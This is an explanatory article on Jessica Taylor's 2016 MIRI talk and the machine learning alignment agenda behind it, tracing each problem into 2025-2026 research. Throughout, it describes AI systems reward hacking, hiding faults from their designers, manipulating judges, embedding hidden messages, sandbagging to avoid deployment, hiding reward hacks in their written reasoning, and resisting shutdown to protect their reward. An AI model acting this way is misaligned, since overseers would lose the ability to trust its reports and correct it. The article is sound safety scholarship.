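# Jessica Taylor's "Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk" and MIRI's machine learning agenda

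## What did the talk set out to do?

"Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk" is a talk that Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave on 6 August 2016 at EA Global in San Francisco. EA Global is a conference series of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Taylor addressed the technical question of how developers could get highly capable future AI systems to act as intended, assuming those systems resemble the machine learning systems of 2016. She described six problems that she expected to appear, or to get worse, as systems improve, and eight lines of research that might help.

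MIRI is a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California. Since 2013, its main aim had been technical progress on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In its plans for 2016 and 2017, MIRI described its focus as the most long-term, high-stakes and poorly understood parts of that problem, where academic and commercial incentives do least to encourage research.

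Taylor announced the research programme on MIRI's blog on 4 May 2016, three months before the talk. She, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who made up half of the team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least the next year. On 27 July, the three of them and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published the full statement, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which surveys the eight research areas. The programme is called the AAMLS agenda for short, after the paper's initials. In *New paper*, the post announcing the paper, MIRI said it would split its research time about equally between the agenda and its older work.

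The talk followed ten days later. In the slides, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) set aside about 45 minutes for the talk and 15 for questions. MIRI published Taylor's written version under the same title on 28 February 2017. She still hoped to hire several researchers for the team then, but MIRI cut back the work later that year.

### The machine learning behind the talk

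In machine learning, programmers supply examples, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts a system until its outputs fit them. The programmers do not write out the rule that the system follows. Deep learning is machine learning with large neural networks, which contain a great many adjustable numbers.

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. To build one that recognizes cats, developers collect images that people have labelled "cat" or "not cat", train the classifier to reproduce those labels, and then rely on it to label new images. This works as long as the new images resemble the old ones in relevant ways. Taylor's example of a failure is a training set that contains only house cats and dogs, which doesn't establish whether a wild cat should count as a cat.

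In reinforcement learning, the system, or agent, takes actions and receives a numerical reward instead of being given correct answers. Training makes it better at choosing actions that bring high future reward. A computer program can supply the reward, such as the score in a game, or a person can supply it by rating what the agent did. In both cases the reward stands in for what the designers want, and several of the problems in Taylor's talk concern how the two can differ.

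### Tasks, and three assumptions

Taylor's stated goal was to know how to train a smarter-than-human system to carry out one or more large, useful tasks in the world. She meant tasks like "build a million houses" or "cure cancer", which are somewhat concrete, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as a good house. She contrasted these with the goal of learning human values and doing whatever people would consider good after enough reflection, which is too abstract to pick out any particular result.

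Task-directed AI is a system that carries out a fairly concrete task with some human help, rather than pursuing human values in general. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a similar system a "genie" and contrasted it with a "sovereign", which tries to optimize the world on a large scale and over the long term. People would help a task-directed system by clarifying the goal and by evaluating and carrying out its plans, but the system should do most of the intellectual work. Taylor also wanted it to need not much more computing power than competing systems, because a safe system that ran exponentially slower would presumably lose out to an unsafe one.

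Taylor hoped that task-directed AI, though modest, would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, and that people could then work on more ambitious systems under less time pressure. She did not say which tasks would prevent a catastrophe, and her two examples, building houses and curing cancer, obviously would not.

The agenda rests on three assumptions. The first is that future AI systems are likely to resemble more powerful versions of present-day machine learning in many ways, and to rely heavily on something like deep learning. The second is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability, is likely to arrive within a couple of decades. The third is that task-directed AGI is a good thing to build, and that researchers can make progress on it now. The slides by Taylor and colleagues use "might" where the later post uses "likely",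 and they give the period as 20 years.

Taylor was not confident that all three assumptions were true, but she thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention from AI researchers as the most likely alternatives. In footnotes to the post, she also gave reasons to do the same research without accepting two of them. Someone who expects AGI to differ from modern machine learning in most respects could still study the machine learning parts, because they are easier to work on today and later developments are unlikely to make them completely irrelevant. Someone who expects AGI to take much longer could still concentrate on the early scenarios, because those are the urgent ones. On this reading, the assumptions about technology and timing are judgments about where research is most useful, which are easier to defend than forecasts. Taylor gave no similar argument for the assumption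 about task-directed AI, so a good part of the agenda loses its purpose if building such AI is a mistake.

### Imagining a higher score

Nobody in 2016 could know what algorithms, data or hardware a future system would use. Taylor therefore started with the tasks on which people already train machine learning systems and supposed that the scores would keep rising. Researchers can then ask what would fail as the scores rise, and what research today would make those failures less likely or less harmful.

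The paper gives the example of a programmer who trains a reinforcement learner to play a video game, using the game's score as the reward. While the learner is weak, playing the game is the best way it can find to score points. A stronger learner finds a glitch that yields far more points than ordinary play, so it exploits the glitch and ignores the parts of the game that the programmer cared about. The objective is the same in both cases, and the result is worse for the programmer only because the learner is better at finding ways to satisfy it.

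Behaviour of this kind is now common enough to interfere with testing. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies at a higher detected rate than any other public model it had run on the same setup. METR thinks the prompts used in testing can also affect these rates.

Taylor and colleagues also argued that a learner has an incentive to conceal a fault in its objective if it can represent the fact that its designers would want to repair it. The learner is unlikely to achieve its current objective once somebody has replaced that objective. Testing then becomes less informative as the system becomes more capable. This is partly why they did not count a safety method as a long-term solution if it depends on the system's ignorance of some discoverable fact or its failure to think of some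 strategy. They had in mind guarantees as strong as zero significant mistakes after a certain period.

The method reveals failures that come from pursuing a familiar objective more skillfully, but it would miss failures specific to training techniques that nobody had yet invented.

### Six problems and eight directions

Most of Taylor's problems call for a single line of research. Side effects call for three.

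| Problem in the talk | Research direction | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Actions are hard to evaluate | Informed oversight | Train a system to act, and to report on its actions, so that an overseer can assess them accurately |
| Ambiguous test examples | Inductive ambiguity identification | Detect when the training data do not settle how to classify a new case |
| Difficulty imitating human behaviour | Robust human imitation | Train a system to do what a human would do, with some guarantee that the imitation is faithful |
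| Difficulty specifying goals about the real world | Generalizable environmental goals | Define goals by the state of the world itself, instead of by sensor readings or rewards |
| Negative side effects | Impact measures | Penalize a plan's effects on the world, to discourage unintended ones |
| Negative side effects | Mild optimization | Pursue a goal well enough and then stop |
| Negative side effects | Averting instrumental incentives | Remove the reasons to seek resources, influence or continued operation that arise from almost any goal |
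| Edge cases that still satisfy the goal | Conservative concepts | Learn categories that leave out strange borderline examples, at the price of rejecting some good ones |

The paper also divides the work into value specification and error tolerance. Value specification means writing down, or teaching, an objective that matches what people want. Error tolerance means designing a system that avoids serious harm even when its objective is somewhat wrong. Taylor and colleagues illustrated the need for both with a system that plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators would approve of a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible cures, but not of a plan to spread robotic laboratories across the planet, which might find the cure quickly and damage the biosphere. The designers could give the system an objective that accounts for the biosphere, or build it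 to avoid such drastic actions whatever its objective leaves out.

The authors admitted that the line between reliability and error tolerance is blurry, since avoiding catastrophe is itself something people value. In a chart that accompanied the July announcement, MIRI placed seven of the eight directions under error tolerance and the other, generalizable environmental goals, under reliability. Most of the agenda is therefore based on the expectation that designers will get the goal at least partly wrong.

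### Two neighbouring agendas

Taylor ended the talk by comparing her programme with two others. One is MIRI's older "agent foundations" agenda, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote in 2014 and which seeks a better theory of reasoning and decision-making. One gap in existing theory, she explained, is how to reason well about a mathematical statement without the time or computing power for a full proof. Critch presented MIRI's work on that question at the same conference, in *Logical induction*. The theory sought by agent foundations doesn't depend on how an AI system works, so it would apply to both machine learning and its rivals.

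"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016, has a more empirical focus. They looked for safety problems that researchers could study with the methods available then and perhaps demonstrate in existing systems. Taylor's example was how a reinforcement learner can behave safely while exploring its environment.

The AAMLS agenda lies between agent foundations and "Concrete Problems". It is more tied to machine learning than the former and less tied to present systems than the latter. MIRI said that agent foundations starts with the least understood long-term problems, which probably need the most work, while "Concrete Problems" starts with the long-term problems most applicable to today's systems, which are easiest to connect to existing research. The AAMLS agenda and "Concrete Problems" still share some topics. Both cover side effects,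 and scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems" is close to informed oversight in AAMLS. Taylor and colleagues distinguished these two problems by what makes supervision hard, which is expensive human feedback in scalable oversight and a complex, potentially deceptive system in informed oversight.

Taylor welcomed the variety. Several perspectives make it less likely that everyone misses a key consideration, and if relatively independent approaches reach similar conclusions, researchers can be more confident in them. Agreement among these three is weaker evidence, though, because they were not very independent. Two came from the same institute, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", also supplied many of the initial ideas for the AAMLS agenda.

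### The assumptions in late 2026

The assumption about technology has held up well. Leading companies train large language models, which are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text, and then apply reinforcement learning. Patel (2025) discussed the rapid expansion of this approach with some scepticism in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. The approach may not last in its present form. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects an "age of research" from 2026 onward after five years of scaling, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). But Taylor allowed for better deep learning algorithms, so new ideas of that sort would still fit her assumption.

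Her 20 years end in 2036. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" there, with uneven abilities. In a debate published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems with a fixed stock of computing power and data could keep accelerating AI research for long. Erdil doubts that the evidence supports this, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

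Kokotajlo's colleagues mostly share his urgency. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI to outperform human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030, after predicting "the better part of a decade" just months earlier. Even Erdil's date is only four years outside Taylor's window, and it is for full automation, which is harder to reach than AGI.

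Task-directed AI systems, which carry out the tasks they are given, are now ordinary products. METR measures them by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the time horizon at about 5 hours for one Anthropic model and about 12 for its successor, released two and a half months later, with a wide margin of error on the second. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reported that by November the time horizon was about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities are also getting harder to measure.

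AI systems still need the human help that Taylor expected, and perhaps more. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models their research group's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best model scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

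This leaves open whether task-directed AI can provide the protection Taylor hoped for. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, described a similar aim: a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it. He gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year. He also thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping such a system under control.

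## How can people judge, demonstrate and specify good behaviour?

People can teach a system how to behave by scoring its actions, by giving it human actions to copy, or by defining the result they want. Taylor's talk describes a problem with each method. In all three, people check only part of what the system does, and a more capable system has more ways to go wrong in the part they don't check.

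### Scoring a story

Taylor's example for informed oversight is a system that writes stories and a person who rewards it according to how good each story is. The stories stand in for more important work, such as plans for curing cancer. The system's objective is to write whatever will get a high score from this person, which leads to good stories only if the person understands the work well enough to score it correctly. In the version of the talk that MIRI published, Taylor warned that a system much smarter than the person might manipulate or coerce them into giving a bad story a high score.

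A more intelligent judge may still miss bad behaviour, because some offences are easier to commit than to detect. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that has learned from a large collection of novels and is quite a bit less intelligent than its judge. It could copy one of the novels and reword it enough to defeat a text search. The judge would easily see the copying with both books side by side, but would first have to find the original. Hidden messages are even harder to detect. A system that makes pictures could encrypt a message and place it in details that would otherwise be random noise. A judge without the key, however intelligent, has no effective way to tell the message from the noise.

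One response is to let the overseer see how the system arrived at its action, so that the overseer can use all the information the system had. The drawback, according to LessWrong's *Informed oversight*, is that the overseer must then understand something about how the system thinks. The methods available in 2016 for explaining neural networks were preliminary. According to Taylor and colleagues, they did not yet address systems capable enough to manipulate their supervisors.

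Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, suggested training the system to produce both an action and a report that helps the overseer evaluate that action. If the system writes a story, the report could list the books that the story refers to or copies from. Training would reward informative reports, even when the information lowers the story's score.

It is unclear what such a report should contain in general. A list of copied books would reveal plagiarism but not hidden messages. Designers could require the report to cover hidden messages too, but the system might misbehave in a third way that nobody had considered. Taylor and colleagues did not know what form of report would be open-ended enough to cover such cases.

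The two rewards can also work against each other. In one version of the proposal, the system maximizes the sum of the action's score and the report's score. Saunders pointed out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this causes trouble whenever a good explanation lowers the action's score. Suppose a plagiarized story earns 9 points if the judge misses the copying and 2 if the judge knows about it, and an honest report earns 3. Training then favours silence, because the system gets 9 points for concealing the copying and only 5 (2 + 3) for reporting it. A bigger bonus for the report would fix this case, but the designers would need to know in advance how many points the system can gain by concealing a fault.

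One objection is that the report needs overseeing too, since a system that can deceive the judge with a story can presumably do it with a report. A footnote to the talk on MIRI's blog raises this question and refers readers to the recorded discussion. The paper does not settle it, but its plagiarism example gives part of an answer. If the report names the copied book, the judge can skip the search and just compare the two texts, which is easy. But a false report that nothing was copied is as hard to check as the story itself, so the proposal depends on whether training can make the system report truthfully.

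### Confessions and written reasoning

OpenAI has since tried something very close to the action-plus-report proposal. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a "confession" on request, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone.

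Unlike the version that Saunders criticized, OpenAI's version rewards the confession and the main answer separately. Nothing in the confession can change the reward for the main answer, so the model doesn't lose any reward by admitting a fault. But a model that cheats and then admits it also keeps the reward it got by cheating. As OpenAI acknowledges, confessions therefore expose bad behaviour without discouraging it.

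OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from those in its training. On average, the probability that it disobeyed its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. The share of disobedience that went unconfessed was higher, because the model obeyed its instructions in some of the tests. If it had disobeyed in half of them, for example, it would have failed to confess in about 9% of the cases where it disobeyed.

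Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the model usually won't learn to fool the second judge as well, because honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. They imagine a programming task so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training will favour the trick. This is called reward hacking, and the video game glitch was another example. When the model has to confess, it knows where the fault is and can show how the trick worked, so the judge has only one thing to check. Even if a lie would also fool the confession judge half the time, honesty earns more reward on average as long as the judge can verify a true admission more than half the time.

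An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this argument. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. In one case, the model was asked to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words. It wrote sentences of other lengths and labelled them "(12)" or "(18)", which helped it get past the judge. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the main answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its failures. Barak and colleagues think the judge could verify a miscount once the confession had pointed it out.

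The argument is weaker for faults that the model doesn't recognize as faults. Most of the missed confessions occurred because the model was really confused, for example by ambiguous instructions, or hadn't noticed its mistake. Results also varied between tests. In one, the instructions gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose by saying that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. After confession training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out the motive, and its confessions on this test appeared to get worse. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline. They also concede that a model might confess honestly to what it is asked about but leave out what nobody thought to ask, which is the same difficulty as the unforeseen third offence in the 2016 paper. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used relatively little computing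 power and data.

Google analysed a small training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of putting direct training pressure on the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of its reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

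In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, and that it taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts more than to stop taking them.

The Google run and the confessions experiments are small, and written reasoning differs from a report for an overseer, but their results agree. Admissions survived training when they were not penalised, and became rarer when training put pressure on the text that contained them. This is a problem for Christiano's proposal, which relied on good reports to lower the scores of bad actions. Developers can still read confessions to find out what a model is doing, but if they use the results to train it, they may lose the honesty that made the confessions useful.

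Written reasoning can't fully replace confessions either. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, and a monitor that read it did better than one that read confessions in many of the comparisons by Barak and colleagues. But Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Outsiders didn't know this when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

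### Copying a person

Robust human imitation is appealing because overseers would have much less to judge if a system only did what a trusted person would do. Taylor and colleagues considered the target "do what a trusted human would have done ...". They argued that if a system pursued this target correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted person had the system's capabilities.

The target is hard to state precisely. For instance, a system might operate on the trusted person's brain to find out what they would have done. In another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers which reward a person seems to be pursuing and then pursues it. This assumes that people pursue a consistent reward, but they are often irrational or badly informed.

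In the talk, the task is to produce the kind of picture that a person would draw. Taylor described generative adversarial networks, a method that trains two systems against each other. An imitator makes pictures, and a distinguisher guesses whether each picture it receives came from the imitator or a person. The imitator's reward depends on fooling the distinguisher, so as the distinguisher gets better at spotting fakes, the imitator has to draw more like a person.

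But the imitation can only be as good as the distinguisher. If the distinguisher is less capable than the imitator, the imitator can do very unhuman things to the picture that are too subtle for the distinguisher to notice. In the paper's question-answering example, a distinguisher that understands grammar but not content will train the imitator to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct. Taylor left open whether the distinguisher must be smarter than the imitator, and by how much. Making the distinguisher very strong may not help either. As Taylor and colleagues remarked about a different problem, a system can be far better at telling things apart than at making them, in which case the imitator might never produce anything that passes.

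Large language models have changed this question because they learn to imitate people without a distinguisher. In pretraining, the main stage of training, a model predicts the next piece of a text and is scored on the probability it gave to what the writer actually wrote. A model gets the best average score when its probabilities match those of human writers. The paper called for a measurable objective on which better imitation always earns a better score, and this is a fairly good answer for written text.

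A good average score does not provide the guarantee of zero significant mistakes that Taylor and colleagues also wanted. Suppose a model answers exactly as people would, except that once in a million answers it does something no person would do. On the usual logarithmic scale, its average score per answer falls by about one millionth, which nobody would notice during training. If the model answers a billion questions, it will do this about a thousand times.

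Pretraining also copies many writers, few of whom are the trusted person with time to think. Developers therefore continue with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. Google DeepMind researchers applied supervised fine-tuning to a Gemini model that had only been through pretraining. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports informal evidence from this work that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from these two stages and not from later ones such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised the researchers, who cautioned against extending it to other model families or future versions of Gemini. Still, it suggests that copying examples accounts for much of the good behaviour in at least one major family of models.

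The 2016 paper also expressed doubt that imitation would scale to difficult work, such as designing a new type of jet engine. To imitate an engineer, a system might need a detailed model of the engineer's psychology, which could be harder to learn than engineering. The success of current models at long tasks doesn't show how far imitation alone would have taken them, because they are trained first to imitate and then, through reinforcement learning, to achieve results. Training for results also requires someone to define which results to reward.

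### Putting a sandwich in the room

Taylor's example for generalizable environmental goals is a robot in a room full of sandwich ingredients. A person watches the robot and rewards it according to how close it comes to making a sandwich. Up to a point, a more capable robot makes sandwiches more reliably, but an extremely capable one can get more reward by taking the reward button away from the person. According to MIRI's slides, it may then press the button repeatedly and prevent anyone from interfering. Taylor wanted to know whether a system could keep improving at making sandwiches without reaching a point where doing something else earned more reward.

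The robot's goal is defined in terms of its reward, which is only a proxy for the sandwich. Adding a camera and a scale makes the sensors harder to fool, but a capable enough system could still fool them all at once. Taylor and colleagues did not expect increasingly elaborate sensors to work for highly capable systems. They wanted a goal under which a system would gain nothing by fooling the sensors, even if it knew how, and they regarded reward hacking in general as a failure to specify such a goal.

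Their proposal assumes that the system has learned a model of the world and can represent the state the world is in. A person puts a real sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the designers record which state the system believes the world to be in. Call this good state G. A full description of any state contains an enormous amount of detail, so a function φ reduces it to a short list of numbers, called features. The utility of a state S is then

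U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

or minus the squared distance between the features of S and the features of G. The highest possible utility is 0, for a state whose features match those of G. A state 3 units away has a utility of −9.

Everything now depends on φ. Taylor and colleagues tested the idea on three states:

| State | What the system has done | What its sensors show now | What they would show later |
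|---|---|---|---|
| A | Put a real sandwich in the room | A sandwich | A sandwich from every angle |
| B | Put a printed photograph in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and tricked the person into pressing the button | A sandwich | A sheet of paper, once the camera moves |
| C | Unplugged its sensors and connected them to a virtual world of its own making | A sandwich | A sandwich from every angle |

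The sensors cannot currently distinguish A from B, but the two states lead to different observations if the system moves the camera. MIRI's agenda therefore suggested choosing features that make future observations easy to predict. Such features would probably differ between A and B, and A would get the higher utility.

This does not work for C, because a good enough virtual world produces the same observations as a real sandwich, whatever the system does next. So features chosen only to predict observations could be identical for A and C.

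For C, the paper considers the moment just before the system enters the virtual world, when it could still turn back and observe that there was no sandwich. The observations possible from that earlier state differ from those possible from A, so its features should be far from A's. The paper then proposes that φ use only "slow" features, which cannot change much in a single step.

Suppose the state just before C lies 10 units from A, and one step can move the features by at most 2. A direct route is never longer than a detour (the triangle inequality), so going from that earlier state to A by way of C covers at least 10 units. The step to C covers at most 2 of those, so C lies at least 8 units from A. If A's features match those of G, then A has a utility of 0 and C has a utility of −64 or less, so the real sandwich has the higher utility.

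Taylor and colleagues offered this as a plausible idea, but did not show that a suitable φ exists or that a system could learn one. The two requirements are also in tension, because prediction favours giving A and C the same features, while slowness is supposed to give them different ones.

A limit on each step doesn't rule out gradual change, either. If the system entered its virtual world in steps that each made turning back only slightly harder, it could cover the whole distance in five steps of 2 units. Lowering the limit would not obviously help, since the limit also applies to honest work. If the room without a sandwich lies 10 units from G, making a real sandwich also takes at least five steps. The argument therefore works only if the move into the virtual world is sudden, and a capable system could choose to make it slow. Taylor later doubted that the problem of environmental goals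 could be stated mathematically.

MIRI's machine learning agenda acknowledges that nobody would expect a system to build a virtual world just to avoid making a sandwich, but suggests that such behaviour is more likely when the real task is very difficult. Language models behave somewhat like this on a small scale. In OpenAI's experiment, counting words was hard and writing "(12)" after a sentence was easy. Like the photograph in state B, the label gave the judge the evidence it was looking for, without the model having to count the words.

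Evidence from training suggests that rising scores can reflect real improvement and exploited loopholes at the same time, whereas Taylor had pictured a tipping point after which a system would stop making sandwiches. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games", training set-ups with deliberate loopholes. The models took shortcuts more often as they became more capable, even while they also truly improved. In one game, models received harmful and harmless prompts in different styles, and learned to behave safely under test conditions and unsafely in realistic ones.

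To separate the two, researchers need a measure that the model has not learned to exploit. In the word-count experiment, OpenAI's stronger evaluator showed that true accuracy was falling while the weak judge's scores rose. This amounts to using a better sensor, which works as long as one is available. Taylor and colleagues hoped not to need one.

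## How can an AI system be kept from extreme plans?

Suppose designers have solved the previous problem, and the robot wants a real sandwich in the room instead of a reward. In MIRI's version of the talk, the robot can simply walk over and make one, with a 99.9% chance of success. Somebody could always switch it off first, and a plan that makes such interruptions less likely might raise the chance of success to 99.9999%. Because the robot compares plans only by their chance of success, even this small gain makes it prefer to keep people away from the switch.

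Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad for them.

### Penalizing impact

One response is to make the system pay for changing the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed the objective

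U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on u and none on R, so that success at the task can never make up for an enormous impact.

To calculate R, the system compares the future in which it is running with the future in which nobody managed to turn it on. Taylor and colleagues describe this as comparing a plan with a policy of doing nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing each future by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The system estimates the probability of each combination of values in both futures, and R is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any combination. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that no system could gain great power without disturbing some of these variables.

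Because R uses probabilities, it doesn't count accidental effects. Suppose the system serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter then happens to decide a close election. Nobody could have predicted the winner from the breakfast, so the probability of each result hardly changes.

The main flaw is that R includes the benefits of the task. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that has to build a house with as little impact as possible. Once the owner moves in, the house may affect the owner's career and the local economy, which all counts as impact. The system might therefore get a better score by building the house and keeping the owner out. A cure for cancer would score even worse, since it would change the life of everyone it saved.

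Their suggested fix uses the causal structure of the system's world model. The penalty would exempt effects of the house's existence and cover all others. The system would then gain nothing by keeping the owner out, but it would still be penalized for tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials. This rule gives the wrong answer in some cases. If the house later collapses because of a bad design, the collapse is exempt because it results from the house, while buying bricks is penalized. They therefore also wanted the system to ask its operator about possible effects.

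Two later measures became the main ones. Relative reachability, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes actions that put states of the world out of reach. Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalizes actions that change how well the system could pursue a list of goals other than its own, compared with doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the changes across those goals, counting gains as well as losses. A robot that disabled its off switch could better pursue almost any goal, so it should incur a large penalty.

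Both measures have been hard to use outside small simulated worlds, partly because they require a view of the world's whole state, according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025). Even so, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the penalty from attainable utility preservation so that weaker overseers can restrain a stronger agent. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on agents built on language models have mostly tested for side effects instead of training agents to avoid them. For example, *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether an agent will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals when its task never mentions the harm.

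### Settling for good enough

A capable system can also go to extremes to keep its measured impact low. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that devotes all its resources to preventing bystanders from noticing it, because their reactions would count as impact. Mild optimization is meant to limit how hard a system pursues any objective, including low impact.

The simplest method is to set a threshold and let the system stop searching once a plan meets it. The robot would then settle on its 99.9% plan if it found that plan first. But a threshold excludes only plans that are likely to fail. If people ask a clever system for at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which would easily meet the threshold.

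Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer, which MIRI presented in 2015. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they are expected to achieve the goal and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 1%, it picks from the best 1% of what people might do.

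This puts a limit on harm. The probabilities of the actions that remain add up to q, so the quantilizer divides each by q to make them add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, a property that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) the harm, which is never negative. Then

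expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (expected harm of the trusted distribution)/q

If actions drawn from the trusted distribution cause a catastrophe one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most 100 times as often, or one time in ten thousand. The risk is this high only if every catastrophic action ranks in the best 1%. The method's main attraction is that designers don't need to know which actions are catastrophic.

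This protection fails when the task is hard. If only one action in a billion solves the task, q must be around one in a billion for the quantilizer to have a good chance of finding it. The bound on the probability of catastrophe is then one millionth divided by one billionth, or 1,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The bound helps only if people would find a solution by chance much more often than they would cause a catastrophe. That seems unlikely for a cure for cancer. Small risks also add up over many decisions. If each decision has a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, 10,000 independent decisions have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

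Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers learned from human demonstrations and did better than the reinforcement learners on all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation only on the hopping task, at q = 1%, and somewhat worse on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations to learn from, which they copied imperfectly.

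### Staying close to a base model

Developers of language models use a similar safeguard. They train a reward model on human judgements to score answers, then train the language model to get high scores. To limit the damage from errors in the scores, they subtract a penalty for departing from how the language model behaved before this stage of training.

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is computed by dividing each output's probability after training by its probability before, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the trained model's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so its divergence from that distribution is at most ln(1/q), or about 4.6 nats for q = 1%.

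But a small divergence doesn't guarantee a similar limit for each output. Suppose training raises an output's frequency from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The output is now a million times likelier, but it contributes only about 0.014 nats to the average because it is still rare.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that errors in the reward can defeat the penalty completely. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward by producing a few wildly overrated outputs. It can do this while barely diverging from the base model and being no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, optimization under a weak enough penalty produces very good results.

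Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two reward models were consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of text that would get unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have incurred a penalty of more than 13 nats for a tiny gain in reward. These results are reassuring about those two models, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and they expect that future rewards could have heavy tails. They concluded that the penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked so far.

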